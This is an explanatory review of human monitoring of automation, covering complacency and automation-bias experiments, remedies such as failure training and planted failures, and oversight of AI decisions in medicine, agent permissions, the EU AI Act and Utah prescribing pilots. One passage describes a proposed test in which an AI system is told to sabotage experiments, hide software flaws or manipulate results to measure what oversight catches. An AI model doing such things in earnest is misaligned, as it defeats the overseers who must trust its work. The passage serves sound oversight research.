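### What people can report about their own monitoring

Someone who agrees that monitoring is a waste of time is reporting a belief that could lead to poor checking, and that belief would be harder to infer from a record of missed failures. The monitoring part of the 2019 scale is better suited to finding such beliefs than the CPRS is. For instance, it might help separate supervisors who think checking is unnecessary from those who think it is important but run out of time.

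People are less able to report lapses in attention, because noticing a lapse takes some of the attention that has lapsed. Missed failures also often leave no trace, as in the 1993 experiment, so someone who missed many could sincerely claim to have watched carefully. When Harbarth and colleagues asked participants whether they had trusted the AI blindly, 88% said no, although the group had followed nearly half of its wrong recommendations. Their answers were related to their scores on the monitoring part of the scale, but those scores were not related to their behaviour.

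More specific questions may help somewhat. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on the use of generative AI, describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues about how people behave when they solve problems with these tools. It distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. These questions are closer to observable behaviour than a question about automation in general, but thoughtless use is the kind people are least likely to notice in themselves.

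Moray's objection applies to the monitoring score too, because the score cannot show whether a person checks a particular machine too little. *Beyond AI Literacy* similarly argues that neither a high nor a low trust score establishes good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence and whether the person's actions fit the risk.

A fair test would give people both the CPRS and the 2019 scale some days before they supervise a system under heavy workload. The experimenter would introduce failures, record where people look, and compare their checking with an optimal rate. About 50 people could reveal a correlation as strong as the one with imagined situations, but detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require nearly 200. Professionals would need a separate test, since the 475 online workers knew automation mainly from everyday products such as car navigation.

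## What reduces missed failures

Most attempts to reduce missed failures have changed the supervisor's task, training or incentives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a search for signals. Evidence of a fault must be available in time, and the supervisor must notice it, interpret it and act. In the 1993 experiment, the evidence stayed on the screen for ten seconds and anyone who looked could recognise it, so reducing those misses requires getting people to look. Someone who reads the evidence and still accepts a wrong diagnosis needs a different remedy.

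The crudest remedy is to remove the automation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested this in a project for NASA. She reports in *Automation* that 80 students did a flight simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced all but six of the events. Of those six, the aided students missed 2.4 on average, and the unaided students missed 0.2. But the aided students responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 against 83.7), even though the aid also gave six wrong instructions. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the misses among those six events but led to a larger number of other errors.

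### Handing the task back for ten minutes

A less drastic remedy is to remove the automation briefly, so that people have to look at the display they have been neglecting. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the usual three tasks in three half-hour sessions. After 40 minutes with automated gauges, one group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose detection rate had fallen below a set standard switched to manual monitoring. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

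All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Over the remaining 40 minutes with automation, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more. People chosen for poor scores tend to improve a little by chance, but that cannot explain the gain in the group where everyone used manual control.

It is less clear why manual control helped. It may have rebuilt the habit of looking at the gauges. It also showed people every malfunction, not just the few that the automation missed. The interruption itself may also have made them reconsider their first impression of the machine. A comparison group that rested for those ten minutes would help separate these explanations.

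People working by hand miss some malfunctions that the automation would have caught, and figures from the earlier experiments give a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the automation catches 14 of 16 malfunctions in ten minutes and the person catches a third of the rest, for a total of 14.7. People doing all three tasks by hand in Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment caught 83%, which would be 13.3 of 16, so about 1.4 more malfunctions are missed during the manual period. At the same rate, the automation will miss eight malfunctions in the next 40 minutes. To make up the difference, the person has to catch about 1.4 more of those eight than before, which means raising their detection rate by about 17 percentage points.

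When automation catches 99% of malfunctions, about 2.6 more are missed during the manual period than if the automation had stayed on. Once it is back on, it misses so few that even a person who caught every one of them would need about four hours to make up the loss. With very reliable equipment, it makes more sense to practise manual control in a simulator or when little is at stake. The main benefit would be readiness for a complete breakdown.

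It also matters which task switches between manual and automatic control. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, this was tracking, not monitoring the gauges. Switching it according to students' brain activity did not significantly improve their performance on any task. Students who could turn on automatic tracking themselves had the added task of deciding when to use it. They managed the fuel worse than students who could not turn it on, and reported a heavier workload.

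In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn found physiological evidence that moving tasks between person and machine can help manage workload. But under heavy traffic, pupil size, a common sign of mental effort, was about the same with permanent manual control as with permanent automation. Hilburn suggested that effort may already have been at its maximum. Returning a task to someone at such a moment could give them more work than they can do.

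### Training with failures in it

Extra practice with working automation has not reduced complacency, but training can also change how people divide their attention. In variable-priority training, the instructor asks people to emphasise different tasks at different times, so they learn how much attention each one needs. Metzger, Duley and colleagues tried this in 2000 and found only a trend towards better monitoring. The method needs no extra practice time, but the evidence is too weak to recommend it on its own.

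Showing people failures has worked better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the spacecraft life-support simulation described earlier, and excluded one for not following the procedure. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid then failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew. In the 100-minute test afterward, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth and thirteenth.

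| Measure | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| People who missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| People who missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Each group had about ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the difference at the first unreported fault is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is much larger than most effects in this field. By the second unreported fault, the people who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. They had apparently learned from the first fault what the other group had learned in training. An untreated fault in the life-support system pushed the system's readings out of range, so even someone who missed the failure could discover it later, unlike people in the 1993 experiment.

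The benefit was limited to the kind of failure people had seen. In both groups, about three-quarters accepted a wrong diagnosis near the end of the test, and people opened only 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's earlier diagnoses. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, where people who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function of an aid.

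That requires a lot of training when an aid has dozens of functions, and a trainer cannot include a failure that nobody has foreseen. Checking more readings would not prevent all the errors that remain after training, since about a fifth of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it is unknown whether the benefit lasts through weeks or months in which the aid works reliably.

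### Warnings and a second person

Warnings and prompts take less effort than training with failures, but they have helped less. In another experiment for NASA, Skitka had 144 students do the flight simulation, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. A third of the crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another third learned that they had to. The remaining crews also learned about two common errors, missing an event the aid does not announce and following an instruction the other instruments contradict. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction from the aid.

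Crews had six opportunities to make each kind of error. On average, they missed 1.9 of the unannounced events, and none of the measures made a significant difference. They followed an average of 3.3 wrong instructions. Crews who had learned about the two errors followed 2.6, compared with 3.8 for crews told that they could check. Neither the order to verify nor the prompt significantly reduced how many wrong instructions crews followed.

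The prompt could hardly have reduced missed events, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so there was no reminder when the aid failed to announce an event. The warnings may also have told people little they did not already believe. In the experiment with 80 students, those with the aid thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still left much of the monitoring to it.

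The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-informed crews followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. Employers still have good reason to teach people about these errors, since doing so takes only a few minutes and reduced one of the errors by about a third.

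A second person costs far more, but pairs in this experiment did not do significantly better than people working alone. If one person misses 31% of events, the average in this experiment, two people who miss events independently should both miss only about 10%. Across six events, the average number missed would fall from 1.9 to 0.6. An experiment of this size had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an improvement that large.

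The pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the displays and worked through 75 multiplication problems. An observer with no second task might have caught more errors, though co-pilots in real aircraft have other work too. A companion study of 48 professional pilots in two-person crews found that the same errors persisted, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it could not measure how much a second pilot helps.

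People may also try less hard when they share a job. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as people working alone. Two supervisors who rely on the same aid may miss the same failures, just as the Royal Majesty's two position readings contained the same error. A second person is more likely to help if they work from separate information and record their judgement before seeing the aid's.

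### Making people answer for the result

Accountability is meant to make a missed failure matter more to the supervisor, which in Moray's terms justifies more frequent checking. It may also counter the feeling that the machine is responsible for the job. In Skitka's first experiment, students with an aid who said it let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44).

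The effect of accountability depends on what people have to justify. In a 2000 study of 181 people, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid. Having to justify their tracking or speed did not help. This fits the attentional account, because someone who has to justify their tracking has a reason to watch the tracking circle and neglect the gauges. Rewarding supervisors for the number of cases they clear may likewise give them a reason to check less.

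Results in other settings are mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots of highly automated aircraft that they were accountable, and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Conscientious pilots could also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, which would explain the link between the two.

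In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) used instructions to make some people more engaged and accountable than others in a process-control simulation. After several routine faults, the automated aid failed just as a new fault occurred. People diagnosed and managed this fault much worse than the earlier ones, and the instructions made little difference.

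Accountability had a clearer benefit in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The result may not apply to a supervisor who sees one failure a year, because aids that are wrong as often as these give people frequent reasons to doubt them.

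It is easy to announce that a supervisor will be held accountable, but any extra attention they give the gauges has to be taken from their other tasks. To hold them accountable fairly, an employer would first have to decide how they should divide their time.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks address fatigue. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, argue that perfect sustained attention is impossible and that employers should plan for lapses instead of demanding constant vigilance. They cite research in which lifeguards' performance declined within five minutes under complex conditions, and a theory of vigilance that explains how quickly attention can recover after a brief break. They recommend basing rotation schedules on such evidence and giving machines more of the continuous monitoring.

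This is good advice for a long watch on one display, but it addresses only part of the problem. In the 1993 study, people whose automation had constant reliability missed many more failures than people whose automation had variable reliability. Both groups had worked for the same length of time, so fatigue cannot explain the difference. Giving machines more of the monitoring also creates more automated systems that somebody has to supervise.

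Some apparent fatigue may be a loss of motivation. Sharpe and Tyndall describe an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which tired participants learned that the remaining time depended on how well they did. Their accuracy then returned to its starting level. A supervisor cannot offer such an incentive every half hour. Rotation requires extra staff and handovers, during which the incoming person may not know which readings had begun to look odd.

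### Planting failures without the damage

In a 1993 study, people detected 82% of automation failures when reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. Varying reliability is still a poor design rule, because it keeps people checking by exposing them to real faults. A designer can give people a reason to keep checking without letting the faults do harm.

The better automation in the 1993 study caught 14 of 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. In every other block, it could act as if it had missed five of those 14, leaving the red light off and correcting them after ten seconds if the person had not. The person would then see two failures in one block and seven in the next, as the variable group did.

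If people still detected 82%, they and the automation would together catch 15.6 of the 16 malfunctions in an average block, compared with 15.2 for truly variable reliability and 14.7 for constant high reliability. But some corrections would be delayed by up to ten seconds, and people would have more work to do.

The schedule of planted failures probably matters, because tests that come at a steady rate might become as easy to ignore as the regular faults of the less reliable constant-reliability automation in the 1993 study. Supervisors would also have to find out when they had missed a test, as Bahner and colleagues' trainees did, because otherwise they would learn nothing from it. Once they know that some failures are planted, they may take each failure less seriously, unless their employer keeps a record of the results.

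Airport security uses a version of this method. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. A fake fault in an aircraft or a chemical plant is more dangerous than a fake X-ray image, because the supervisor might shut down equipment that was working. The system would have to intercept that response, and its designers would have to make sure the test never hid a real fault.

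Planting failures also lets an employer measure detection much faster than normal operation does. With automation that catches 99% of malfunctions, a supervisor in the 1993 simulation would need about 21 hours to encounter 20 real failures, and a pilot might never encounter that many. An employer could plant 20 in a week. That is enough to distinguish someone who catches about 33% of failures from someone who catches 80%, but not 75% from 82%.

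*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for organisations that use AI in their research. In a controlled copy of its normal working environment, an organisation would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden flaws in software or manipulate test results, then report the percentage of these actions that its oversight caught. The paper rates the feasibility as low to moderate and acknowledges that performance in such experiments differs somewhat from performance in real work. The percentage would not show whether the tests themselves make reviewers more alert. Testing that would require giving the same unexpected failure to reviewers who regularly face planted failures and to reviewers who do not, then comparing how the two groups perform.

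### What choosing staff by questionnaire could add

An employer could also leave the task alone and choose people who are less prone to complacency. Suppose a questionnaire has a correlation of r with detection rates, ignoring the sign, and the employer hires the better-scoring half of the applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that half is 0.80 standard deviations better than the average applicant on the questionnaire. The expected improvement in detection, also in standard deviations, is

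gain = 0.80 × r.

The 1993 CPRS correlation of 0.42 gives a gain of 0.34 standard deviations. That correlation came only from high scorers in a very small sample, so applying it to all applicants probably overstates the gain. With a correlation of 0.20, the gain is 0.16 standard deviations.

In the 2009 experiment by Singh and colleagues, people detected about 49% of failures, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points. On those figures, selection would raise the average detection rate to about 61% with the higher correlation or 55% with the lower one. If the automation catches 87.5% of malfunctions alone, selection would raise the total caught by person and machine by only 1.5 or 0.7 percentage points.

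The next table compares selection with changes to the task or training. The last row also uses the standard deviation from 2009 as an estimate of how much individuals differ.

| Change | What it improved | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the better-scoring half, correlation 0.20 | Detection of failures (expected) | 0.16 |
| Hiring the better-scoring half, correlation 0.42 | Detection of failures (expected) | 0.34 |
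| Teaching people about common errors | Resistance to wrong instructions | 0.75 |
| Showing people missed faults in training | Looking while the aid is silent | About 0.9 |
| Variable instead of constant reliability | Detection of failures | About 1.4 |

These outcomes are not interchangeable. Teaching people about common errors, for example, had no significant effect on missed events. Small experiments that find a significant effect also often exaggerate its size. But even if the true effects of the last three changes were half the reported size, each would exceed the gain from selection at the higher correlation. The changes would also help existing staff, whereas selection helps only as the employer replaces them.

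A stricter employer who hired only the best-scoring tenth of applicants could expect a gain in failure detection of 0.74 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.42, or 0.35 if it is 0.20. But this requires ten applicants for every post and leaves less room to choose people for their knowledge of the equipment. Many applicants would also be misjudged. If an employer hires the better-scoring half, about 36% of those hired would be below the median at detecting failures with a correlation of 0.42, and about 44% with 0.20. The same percentages of rejected applicants would be above the median.

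Job applicants also have a reason to give the answers an employer wants, unlike the students who filled in the CPRS for course credit. Few people applying to supervise a machine would agree that monitoring it is a waste of time. A trial on the actual system with planted failures would be harder to fake. If trial results correlated at 0.60 with later detection, hiring the better-scoring half of applicants would raise average detection by 0.48 standard deviations. The trial would also give every applicant some experience of how the machine fails.

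## What the findings imply for people who oversee automated decisions

Many people now supervise automation by reviewing its decisions rather than watching its gauges. For example, a doctor approves a prescription that software has drafted, or a programmer lets an AI agent delete a file. Some failures are easier to catch in this kind of work than in the simulated cockpit, and others are harder, so the laboratory detection rates do not apply directly.

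### From watching gauges to reviewing decisions

| Feature | Simulated cockpit, 1993 | Review of automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Competing work | Two manual tasks that soon go wrong if neglected | Other cases in the queue, and often the reviewer's own work |
| Rarity of error | Two to seven failures in ten minutes | From several in ten cases to fewer than one in a hundred |
| Time to respond | Ten seconds | Usually minutes or more, unless the employer sets a quota |
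| Visibility of the error | A pointer off centre, plain to anyone who looked | Often low, because wrong output can look just like correct output |
| Feedback after a miss | None | Often late, sometimes none |

Reviewers usually have more time than the participants in the cockpit did. A participant could miss a failure by attending to the fuel for ten seconds, whereas a doctor can leave a prescription on the screen until there is time to read it. Competing work still matters, but it shortens the time reviewers spend on each case instead of making them look away. A reviewer with 60 cases to clear in an hour has an average of one minute for each, even if no single case has a deadline.

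Errors are often harder to see than they were in the cockpit. A doctor may have to compare a prescription with the patient's allergies, other medicines and history to find out that the drug is wrong for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers may therefore be especially likely to miss errors that take a lot of expertise to find.

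Errors can also be much rarer. If an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer sees 40 cases a day, the reviewer will see an error about every two and a half working days. A reviewer who notices a third of them will find one about every seven or eight working days. The reviewer may never learn about the errors they miss. A wrongly rejected loan applicant may go to another bank, and a patient given the wrong cream may stop using it without telling anyone. Like the participants in 1993, the reviewer can easily take this lack of feedback as evidence that the system works.

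Reviewing automated decisions, unlike watching gauges, requires a person to decide on each case. For example, a doctor has to press "approve" before a prescription can go out, so each one gets at least a moment of attention. The usual mistake is therefore accepting something wrong rather than overlooking it altogether.

### Two kinds of error with a shared cause

Researchers call it a commission error when someone follows wrong advice from an automated aid, and an omission error when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the distinction to therapy, where a psychologist may follow an AI system against the clinical evidence or fail to act because the system gave no prompt.

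In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley grouped monitoring failures and biased decisions as results of relying too much on automation. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. In their model, a person's complacency potential combines with workload and the automation's track record to narrow what the person looks at or thinks about. This narrowing does no harm while the automation works, and each success encourages more of it. When the automation fails, the person makes an omission error if the aid gave no alert, or a commission error if it gave wrong advice. A failure with obvious consequences makes the person more careful for a while.

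Reviewers can also make commission errors while paying attention. They may weigh the evidence carefully and still follow an aid that has usually been more accurate than they are. That policy is sensible, but it produces an error when the aid is wrong.

Errors with the same cause may need different remedies. Trainees who saw an aid miss faults became better at catching missed faults but not at rejecting wrong diagnoses. This matters in an insurance office where software flags 5% of claims as suspicious and staff examine only those. Training staff to question the flags would reduce commission errors, but they would still miss fraudulent claims among the 95% they don't examine.

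### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments give the clearest figures for commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

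| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps overstate the harm, though, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten", which must refer to odds unless fewer than one decision in ten was accurate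 without help.

Real AI systems are often wrong much less than 30% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which each pathologist read cases both with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists did better with the AI more often than they did worse. They did worse in 32 readings, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output.

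Those 12 readings are only 0.2% of the total, but they are 10% of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong. The AI could mislead pathologists only in cases they would have got right unaided, so the share would be higher if it counted only those cases. If they would have been right in 60 of the 120, for example, the AI misled them in 20% of those cases. The trial is good evidence for using this AI, but weaker evidence that pathologists will catch its mistakes.

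In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases from real hospital admission records, seeing a language model's answer before their second attempt and its reasoning before their third. After a biased answer, their second attempts were much more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 45.9, 95% confidence interval 6.2 to 5,868). The interval is so wide that the size of the effect is essentially unknown.

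The outcome also groups physicians who kept the same diagnosis after bad advice, and may have resisted it, with those who changed to a worse one. The finding that the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect (an odds ratio of 54.2, again with a very wide interval) is more useful. Physicians rated biased answers lower, so many apparently noticed that something was wrong without finding the right diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

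*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that found no sign that doctors simply copied the chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the groups' notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway. Without cases in which the chatbot was known to be wrong, the trial cannot show how often physicians would have rejected an error.

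*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence also comes from written cases rather than consultations in progress. A doctor reading a case in an experiment has no patient waiting. Under real workload, the doctor may check the advice less, or may know the patient well enough to notice when it is wrong.

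### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents often ask their users for permission as they work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment comparing three ways to handle permission. Participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. One group allowed or denied every action. For the second, the assistant went ahead when it judged that an action fitted the request and asked when it was unsure. The third group wrote standing rules in advance.

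Each arrangement has a weakness. People who must approve every action may start approving without reading. If the assistant requests approval only when it is unsure, the user never sees the actions it wrongly classifies as safe, which can lead to omission errors. Standing rules cover only what the user thought of beforehand. Participants had less than a minute per action, but the whole session took only about 15 minutes, so they had little time to grow tired of approving. A programmer who works with an agent every day may face far more requests.

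*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people also follow an agent's work as it happens or review the result afterwards. How closely they check depends on the task's risk and importance, their trust in the agent and the time available. The study warns that repeated approval "may reflect fatigue rather than preference". A tool that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking could therefore skip approval for actions that users had accepted only because they were tired. The study recommends showing more clearly what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it, which would help people focus on the actions that matter.

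Clearer requests would not solve the whole problem, since even people who check actively can miss silent defects in an agent's work.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess credit. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

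- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article names as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

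When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed that date through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

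The list covers both kinds of error. Monitoring for faults is meant to prevent omission errors, and awareness of automation bias mainly targets commission errors. But being aware of a bias only partly protects against it, as Skitka's experiment with warnings showed. The power to override an output helps only if the person notices that the output is wrong.

The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A company could provide clear screens, good training and a stop button, and its customers' reviewers could still approve nearly everything. The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" gives regulators some room to demand evidence of performance, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

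### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a limited set of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) described three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article for Becker's Hospital Review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, review each decision afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample.

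Other reports differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage and that the final stage uses a 10% sample each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a weekly sample, as Bruce does.

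A small sample can easily contain no errors, and a reviewer can miss those it does contain. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer notices a share d of its errors, the chance of catching at least one error in n cases is

1 − (1 − e·d)ⁿ.

The table uses an assumed error rate of 1% of prescriptions. The sample of 50 and the detection rates of 33% and 82% are illustrative. The detection rates come from the 1993 cockpit experiment, not from physicians.

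| Cases reviewed | Reviewer notices 33% of errors | Reviewer notices 82% of errors | Reviewer notices every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one sample) | 15% | 34% | 39% |
| 100 | 28% | 56% | 63% |
| 500 | 81% | 98% | 99% |

Even a perfect reviewer would find nothing wrong in about three samples out of five, so a week with no errors found is very weak evidence about either the system or the reviewer. A reviewer who checks 50 new cases every week would need 19 weeks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error at the lower detection rate, or eight weeks at the higher one. If the sample is 10% of all prescriptions, patients would receive about 30 wrong prescriptions for each one the reviewer catches at the lower rate, and about 12 at the higher rate.

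The company says physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or is escalated. This is sensible because it directs attention to cases where something has visibly gone wrong. It does not cover a wrong prescription that the system issues with no sign of trouble, much like the green "OK" light staying on in the cockpit.

The company told ABC News that the system can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Agreement is an ambiguous measure because it rises both when the AI gets better and when physicians defer to it more. Suppose that physicians never object to a correct prescription and that the company compares each physician's verdict with the AI's. A system that is wrong in 6% of cases would then just reach 95% agreement if physicians noticed 82% of its errors, and so would a system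 that is wrong in 15% of cases if they noticed only 33%.

The physicians could avoid this problem by recording their own choice of treatment before seeing the AI's. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, but that agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had decided independently. The adverse-event target has a different weakness, because even with no serious events among 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Serious harm from acne cream is presumably far rarer than that, but the first stage is too small to prove it.

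Utah had already faced a dispute over staged review in an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, arguing in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal at that stage. The strength of that argument depends on how well the physicians review the renewals.

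A status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. The company had analysed the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about the errors that physicians noticed, but an error that both the AI and the physician missed would not have appeared among these cases.

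### Whether human review is worth requiring

One view is that oversight rules assign people a job they do badly: staying alert for rare errors in a system that is usually right, often with other work waiting. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" of automation to describe how designers and managers can automate whatever the technology allows and leave the human role as a by-product. A reviewer in that position may mainly serve to take the blame. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in pilots like Utah's becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But if people are as bad at staying alert as the first view holds, continuous review would not catch many more of the hard errors, and might wear reviewers out.

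Defenders of review can answer that a poor safeguard is better than none. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and physicians see each one before it goes out, catching even 33% of the errors would stop more than three per thousand prescriptions, and catching 82% would stop about eight. Checking a sample of prescriptions afterward protects few individual patients, but over several months it can reveal a recurring fault in time to correct it. The Utah Department of Commerce also expects its pilots to produce evidence that nobody could get without trying the technology. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello thought the renewal pilot deserved thoughtful analysis rather than dismissal, but noted that it had released little information about the system's performance and had no plan for an independent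 evaluation.

The defenders' arithmetic omits the correct decisions that reviewers sometimes overturn. A physician who wrongly rejected 1% of the 990 correct prescriptions in a thousand would make about ten mistakes, more than the number of errors caught at either detection rate. This may be acceptable for acne, where a short delay usually does less harm than the wrong drug, but it may not be for a loan or an urgent treatment.

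Having a reviewer can also lead people to accept a less accurate system. If reviewers catch a third of errors, a reviewed system that is wrong in 1.5% of cases lets through as many errors as an unreviewed system that is wrong in 1%. A regulator who allows the higher error rate because a person is checking therefore gains no accuracy from the review. To avoid this, the regulator could set a standard for the AI alone and require separate evidence of how many of the remaining errors reviewers catch.
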